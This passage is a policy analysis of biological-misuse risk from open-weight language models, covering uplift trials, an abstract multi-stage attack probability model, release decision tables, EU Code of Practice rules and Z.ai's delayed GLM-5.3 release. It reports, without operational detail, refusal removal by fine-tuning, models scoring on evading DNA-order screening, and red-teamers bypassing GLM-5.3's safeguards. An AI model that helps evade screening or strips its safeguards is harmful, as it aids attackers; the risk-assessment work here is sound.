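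Results on written tasks are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the trial that Zhang describes, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the AI models did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices evidently ignored or spoiled some of the correct answers, so a model's own score overstates how well a novice would do with it. Two models with the same score could also help novices by different amounts if one gives clearer explanations.

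In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 36 people with varying expertise draw up attack plans, with or without one of two AI models. The models made almost no difference. But they were older than any model at issue here, and their refusals hindered the participants. Someone with an open model could remove the refusals.

People who already know some biology may gain more than novices do. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among 50 experts and 0.25 points among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 participants in which biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. That difference was significant, though no plan was fully workable.

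SecureBio's own staff drew a similar distinction after about 22 hours of conversation with GPT-5.5. They thought its general answers to sensitive questions would probably be of limited help to novices but might still help an experienced person choose a direction. An open model without refusals would not have to keep its answers general. GPT-5.5 also misread a scientific paper and defended the mistake until an expert pointed it out, and a novice might not have caught it.

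If trained people gain more from AI than novices do, a capable open model could add substantially to the risk even if it doesn't help novices enough to reach either company's lower threshold. But there are far fewer trained people than novices, so it isn't clear which group would account for more of the risk.

### An attack as a series of stages

A simple model helps to reconcile large gains on paper with small gains in the laboratory. Suppose an attack consists of several stages and fails if any one of them fails. Its chance of success is then the product

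P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pᵢ is the chance of completing stage i for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. The table works through this with four abstract stages. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Without AI | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
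| Whole attack | 2.0% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 12.8% |

Model X greatly helps attackers with stages A and B, which we can treat as mostly a matter of knowledge, and slightly more than doubles the chance of a successful attack. Model Y is even better at both stages and almost never fails at either, but it raises the overall chance only a little further because most attackers fail at other stages. Even a model that guaranteed success at A and B could not raise the overall chance above 5%. If people already complete a stage with probability p, help with that stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, which is 1.25 for stage A and 10 for stage C.

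Model Z is no more helpful than Model X on stages A and B, but it triples the chance of completing stage C. This makes Z about three times as dangerous as X, yet a test that covers only A and B would give both models the same score. The VCT also covers only some of the stages, which is the main reason to doubt that models with equal VCT scores are equally dangerous.

By the same arithmetic, once an open model is good enough at the stages where knowledge matters, being a little worse than the best closed model hardly lowers the risk. Suppose Model Y is a leading closed model and Model X is an open model some months behind it. Y would beat X on every test of stages A and B, but an attacker with X would succeed almost as often as one with Y.

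The model also shows why an effect is hard to detect in trials. If 153 people attempted all four stages in two equal groups, we would expect about 1.5 successes without AI and 3.3 with Model X, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would need roughly 900 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. Testing each stage separately is more informative, but small gains multiply across stages, and so does the uncertainty about them. If the ratio of 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated applied at each of three stages, it would nearly triple the overall chance of success, provided that no stage was already close to certain. The ends of their interval would give 0.4 times and 18 times the original chance.

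Using the formula with average success rates for people in general makes an attack look less likely than it is, because people who are skilled at one stage are often skilled at the next. If half of all would-be attackers always complete two stages and the other half always fail at both, the average success rate is 50% at each stage. Multiplying those averages gives 25%, but half of the attackers succeed at both stages. Anterola and colleagues' proposed biology minimum, which relies on experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage, would have to allow for this.

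### Ways around a bottleneck

The table allows for only one way to complete stage C, with a fixed chance of success. A real attacker could try again, look for a different route or find a partner who is good at that stage. If there are three independent ways to complete stage C and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If Model X helps at the other stages, having these alternatives raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 4.3% to 11.6%. A model that only suggested alternatives, without making any of them easier, could therefore do almost as much harm as Model Z.

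The three attempts would probably not be independent, so 27% is an upper estimate for three tries at these odds. A person who fails through clumsiness is likely to fail again for the same reason, and failures cost money and may attract attention. But the objection is sound, because a test that follows a single route can miss the one an attacker would choose.

A stronger version of the objection is that AI could do some of the difficult work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes this for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences, excluded some viral sequences from its training data as a precaution, but other researchers partly restored the missing abilities by training it further. That used to require time and experience in computational biology. General coding assistants now lower the requirement,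 as GovAI illustrates with a case study of a non-expert. A general-purpose open model that is good at programming might therefore add to biological risk even if its own knowledge of virology is poor. In that case, GLM-5.2's good results on programming tests would be more relevant to biology than they seem.

Much of this help still takes place on a computer. GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert on SecureBio's agentic tests, which include programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio also reports that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on evading the software that screens DNA orders, so a model's help extends beyond the stages that depend on textbook knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in the system card of how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself, using a simulated laboratory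 and harmless stand-ins for the organisms.

NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, judges that physical work remains a significant constraint. This agrees with the laboratory trials, but those used models from 2025 and people working by hand. Even if a model can program a robot well, somebody still has to buy, install and supply the robot, and few novices have one. Companies that run experiments for paying customers could remove that obstacle, unless they check who the customers are and what they order.

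Governments can also make a stage harder for all attackers. NTI reports that US lawmakers have introduced the first serious bipartisan bill to require DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders. If screening halved the chance of completing stage C, it would halve the chance of the whole attack succeeding, with either an open or a closed model. Models that help customers evade the screening would reduce that benefit.

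## How strong a presumption the evidence supports and what would rebut it

Nobody has shown that the open models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, or the closed model Claude Opus 4, would help a novice obtain a biological weapon. A presumption about open models therefore depends on how much of the doubt about a closed model also applies to an open one, and on the consequences of being wrong.

### When a failure to clear carries over

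Suppose evaluators clear a model on a test only if it scores below 50%. If a closed model and an open model both score 70% under the same conditions, the evaluators can't clear either one. That doesn't mean either model crosses the danger threshold, because a score above 50% was never supposed to show that.

An open model can score lower than a closed one and still not be cleared by the same test. The limit on Anthropic's agentic virology tasks was 50%, and Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. An open model that scored 20 points lower on each task would get 63% and 52%, both above the limit.

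A developer may still be able to clear a model on other evidence when one test does not support clearing it. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored above 50% on both tasks, but Anthropic cleared it on the overall evidence. The developer of an open model could do the same with evidence of similar quality.

The argument is weaker when the two models were tested differently. Anthropic's plan-drafting trial has no published result for GLM-5.2, so it has not cleared the model, but the missing result is not evidence of danger either. To conclude more, we need grounds to think that people with GLM-5.2 would have done about as well in the trial as people with Opus 4. A public benchmark provides such grounds only to the extent that it predicts results in the trial, so we have to estimate probabilities because logic alone can't settle the matter.

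### A probability example

Let *r* be the chance that the reference model crosses the threshold, and *q* the chance that equal public scores reflect equal ability at the tasks the threshold is about. If they do, the open model crosses exactly when the reference model does. If they don't, the open model may still cross, with a chance *u*. The overall chance that the open model crosses is then

P = q × r + (1 − q) × u

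If *r* is 30%, *q* is 60% and *u* is 5%, the answer is 18% + 2% = 20%. The table keeps *u* at 5% and varies *r* and *q*. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that the reference model crosses | Equal scores 90% likely to mean equal ability | 60% likely | 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54.5% | 38% | 21.5% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 8% | 6.5% |

The open model is more likely than not to cross the threshold in only one of the nine cases, where the reference model probably crosses and the scores are a very good guide. The quality of the comparison matters more when the reference model is more likely to cross. If the reference model has a 60% chance of crossing, the open model's chance falls by 33 percentage points as the scores go from a very good guide to a poor one, compared with only 3 points if the reference model has a 10% chance. In the 10% case, better benchmarks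 would tell us little, and finding out whether the reference model is dangerous would be more useful.

The low value of *u* assumes that an open model that doesn't match the reference model is probably weaker. That is reasonable if the reference is one of today's best closed models, since Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind them in cybersecurity. But it is doubtful if the reference is Opus 4, which the best open models have already passed in general ability. Those open models might also be better than Opus 4 at biology, and could then cross the threshold even if Opus 4 does not.

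Nobody can measure *r* or *q*, so the formula doesn't produce a real estimate. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt guessed about 35% for o3 and 25% for gpt-oss-120b, two models with similar scores. If *u* is 5%, those guesses imply that *q* is about two thirds, although Greenblatt did not derive them this way.

The evidence doesn't establish that a leading open model *probably* crosses the lower biology threshold. That would require a high value of *r*, which Anthropic's assessments of its models don't clearly support. It is much easier to defend the claim that the chance is too large to ignore, though the level at which that becomes true depends on the consequences of a mistake.

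### The costs of error and the burden of proof

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights it has already published. Wrongly withholding a model is therefore easier to correct than wrongly publishing it. Withholding it still deprives the public of the benefits of open weights for research and access, and leaves a few large companies with less competition. Some of these losses are permanent, because a start-up that shuts down for lack of a good model won't reopen when the weights are released.

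Suppose, again with invented numbers, that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 and causes additional harm of 200 if the model crosses the threshold. Testing the model for three months first would reduce the benefits to 9. The tests pass every safe model and one in five dangerous models. The table shows the average result of each choice.

| Chance that the model crosses | Publish now | Test first, publish if it passes | Never publish |
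|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 2% | 6.0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 10% | −10.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 30% | −50.0 | −5.2 | 0 |

If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, publishing it now is better than never publishing it, but testing it first is better still. So a low probability can justify a delay even when it would not justify a ban. With these numbers, testing first is the best choice when the chance is between about 0.7% and 19%. At 30%, passing the test isn't enough to justify publishing, because a model that passes still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous.

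The result depends heavily on the figure of 200, the harm this release adds. The exposure factor that Anterola and colleagues propose for open weights would raise it. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, the added harm might be only 20, and publishing now would be better than never publishing whenever the chance is below 50%. Releasing a duplicate therefore requires less evidence than releasing the first open model at its level, though small additions of harm still accumulate.

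Before release, the burden of proof should fall on the developer. Only the developer has the weights and the training data, so it can produce the evidence most easily, and nobody can reverse the release it is about to make. After release, a presumption can no longer keep the model behind safeguards, but DNA-synthesis companies and hosting companies can still use it to decide what to prepare for, and it can inform the decision about the next model. By then, government institutes can run the tests themselves.

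If developers have no realistic way to meet the burden, the presumption is effectively a ban. This worry is serious because Anthropic already struggles to rule out danger for its own models. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on releasing weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use them. A workable standard would require the developer to make the danger unlikely enough for release to be worthwhile, without requiring proof of safety.

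### Evidence that would rebut the presumption

In the example above, an open model with a 20% chance of crossing the threshold would still have a 4.8% chance after passing the tests. That is slightly too high, since with benefits of 9 and harm of 200, publishing is worthwhile only below 4.5%. Passing a second set of tests of the same quality would lower the chance to 1%, but only if the two sets miss dangerous models for different reasons. If both evaluators used the same poor prompts, the second pass would add almost no evidence.

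**Rerunning the original test** is the most direct way to rebut the presumption. Anthropic could run its plan-drafting trial on the open model, or give a government institute the grading rubric in confidence to do so. Ideally, other participants in the same trial would use Opus 4, to make the results comparable. If people gained clearly less from the open model, the doubt about Opus 4 would no longer apply to the open model. Showing this would require much larger groups than Anthropic's trial had.

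**Worst-case fine-tuning** tests how dangerous an attacker could make a model by training it further. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary testing through prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while tampering with the weights gives a tighter upper bound. Evaluators should also try other methods, such as editing the weights directly or merging the model with another. The developer should publish the level that counts as dangerous before testing starts, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

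The result also depends on the evaluator's budget. The post-training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 raised its score on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, from 4.6 to 28.3, according to the German site KIberblick's article on *GLM-5.3*. An evaluator who fine-tuned GLM-5.2 for a few days would probably have missed most of that improvement. Few misusers have the resources of Z.ai, the model's developer, so a modest budget may be right for assessing misuse of the weights as released. But a pass for those weights doesn't cover the stronger models that other companies may build from them and publish.

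Biology tasks that no developer has seen would show whether an open model's scores come from ability or from familiarity with the questions. Evaluators would have to give the same tasks to the reference model and run both models without refusals. A clearly lower score for the open model would partly rebut the presumption, and more strongly if the tasks covered more stages of an attack. Equal scores would strengthen the presumption.

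A human trial of the open model would measure uplift directly, but finding no significant effect would not be enough to rebut the presumption. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect, but it could not exclude a large one. A developer would need a trial precise enough to exclude any effect above a level set in advance, and the participants would have to include people with some training in biology, not only novices.

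**Removing hazardous material from the training data** has the advantage that fine-tuning cannot recover knowledge the model never had, and Tse and colleagues report that it does not make models worse at unrelated tasks. But nobody yet knows which material produces which abilities, so a developer can't show that a model is safe just by listing what it removed. Outsiders usually can't check the list either, because developers rarely publish the training data with the weights. The claim that the model is safe becomes convincing when the filtered model also does badly on biology tests after fine-tuning and with a search tool.

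### Arguing from similarity to safety in the EU

European rules already let a developer use similarity as evidence that a model is safe, rather than dangerous. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A developer that follows the code can argue that its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model".

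In the July 2025 text, a model can serve as the reference for a given risk, such as biological attacks, under three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code came out, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others only if the developer has everything a full assessment would require, including the weights.
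- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially add to the risk.
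- There are no known differences, including in safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in what it knows about the reference.

In return, the developer no longer has to arrange independent external testing for that risk. It may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

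An open-weight developer could not use these rules to argue that its model is safe because it matches Opus 4. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so it meets the condition on dates, but other companies don't have its weights. Even if the two models scored equally, the open model would lack Anthropic's classifiers and account bans, and a known difference in safeguards like this defeats the claim.

An older open model would be easier to use as a reference, because anyone can inspect its weights. DeepSeek's R1-0528 came out before the code, so it meets the date condition, although nobody appears to have published an assessment of it against a danger threshold. This weakness in the rules is limited, because GLM-5.2 scores far higher than R1-0528 on software tasks, and Z.ai could hardly present the two as similar in a risk such as cyberattacks. A newer reference model needs a full assessment, and the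 wording suggests that a model which skipped parts of it by claiming similarity would not qualify. If so, developers can't move up step by step, using each model as the reference for the next.

The code is stricter about similarity than most of the public argument over open models. It requires a comparison of designs, safeguards and routes to harm as well as scores, and it makes the developer bear the uncertainty. The same standard would be useful for the presumption. Someone who argues that an open model raises the same doubts as a closed one should also have to show that the tests were relevant and that no known difference, such as filtered training data, invalidates the comparison. But when the remaining uncertainty can't be resolved before release, caution is still the better choice, because wrongly treating a model as safe would do more harm than wrongly treating it as dangerous.

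### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. In its launch post, quoted by traeai, it explained that the model's strong abilities to find and exploit security flaws "create clear dual-use risks". Z.ai wrote in the model card that these abilities had developed faster than it had expected. Axios reported that Z.ai also admitted it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

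Z.ai did not say that GLM-5.3 had crossed a danger threshold. On the company's own tests, the model scored 84.5% at finding flaws, just ahead of the leading models from Anthropic (83.8%) and OpenAI (83.6%). It scored 54.4% at turning flaws into attacks, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's model and 76.5% for OpenAI's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reports these figures, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register to use the models most capable of such attacks. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

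According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said Z.ai was the first Chinese company, to their knowledge, to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI has since published its risk framework jointly with Z.ai, so it is not disinterested. Z.ai also described new protections that include screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, but only the training goes with the weights.

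Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, two weeks after announcing the model. It said it had used the time for additional safety evaluation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The licence requires a security review by Z.ai before a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue can offer the model as a service. That may influence a few very large hosts, but a criminal group would ignore the requirement. The model's size is more of an obstacle. KIberblick lists the full version at about 1,500 gigabytes, but there is also a compressed version of 467 gigabytes that would just fit on a computer costing a little over €10,000.

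KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what the two weeks had achieved. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of this kind, about twice as long, although Z.ai had presumably begun testing before the announcement. In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They judged that the release had significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

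Holding the weights back for testing was the right kind of precaution for a model whose danger was uncertain. But such a delay can rebut a presumption only if the developer says beforehand which results would stop the release and lets others see the results. The US government's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, and those by Japan's AI Safety Institute and Irregular followed in October. By then Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model, though the findings could still help defenders and inform decisions about the next one.
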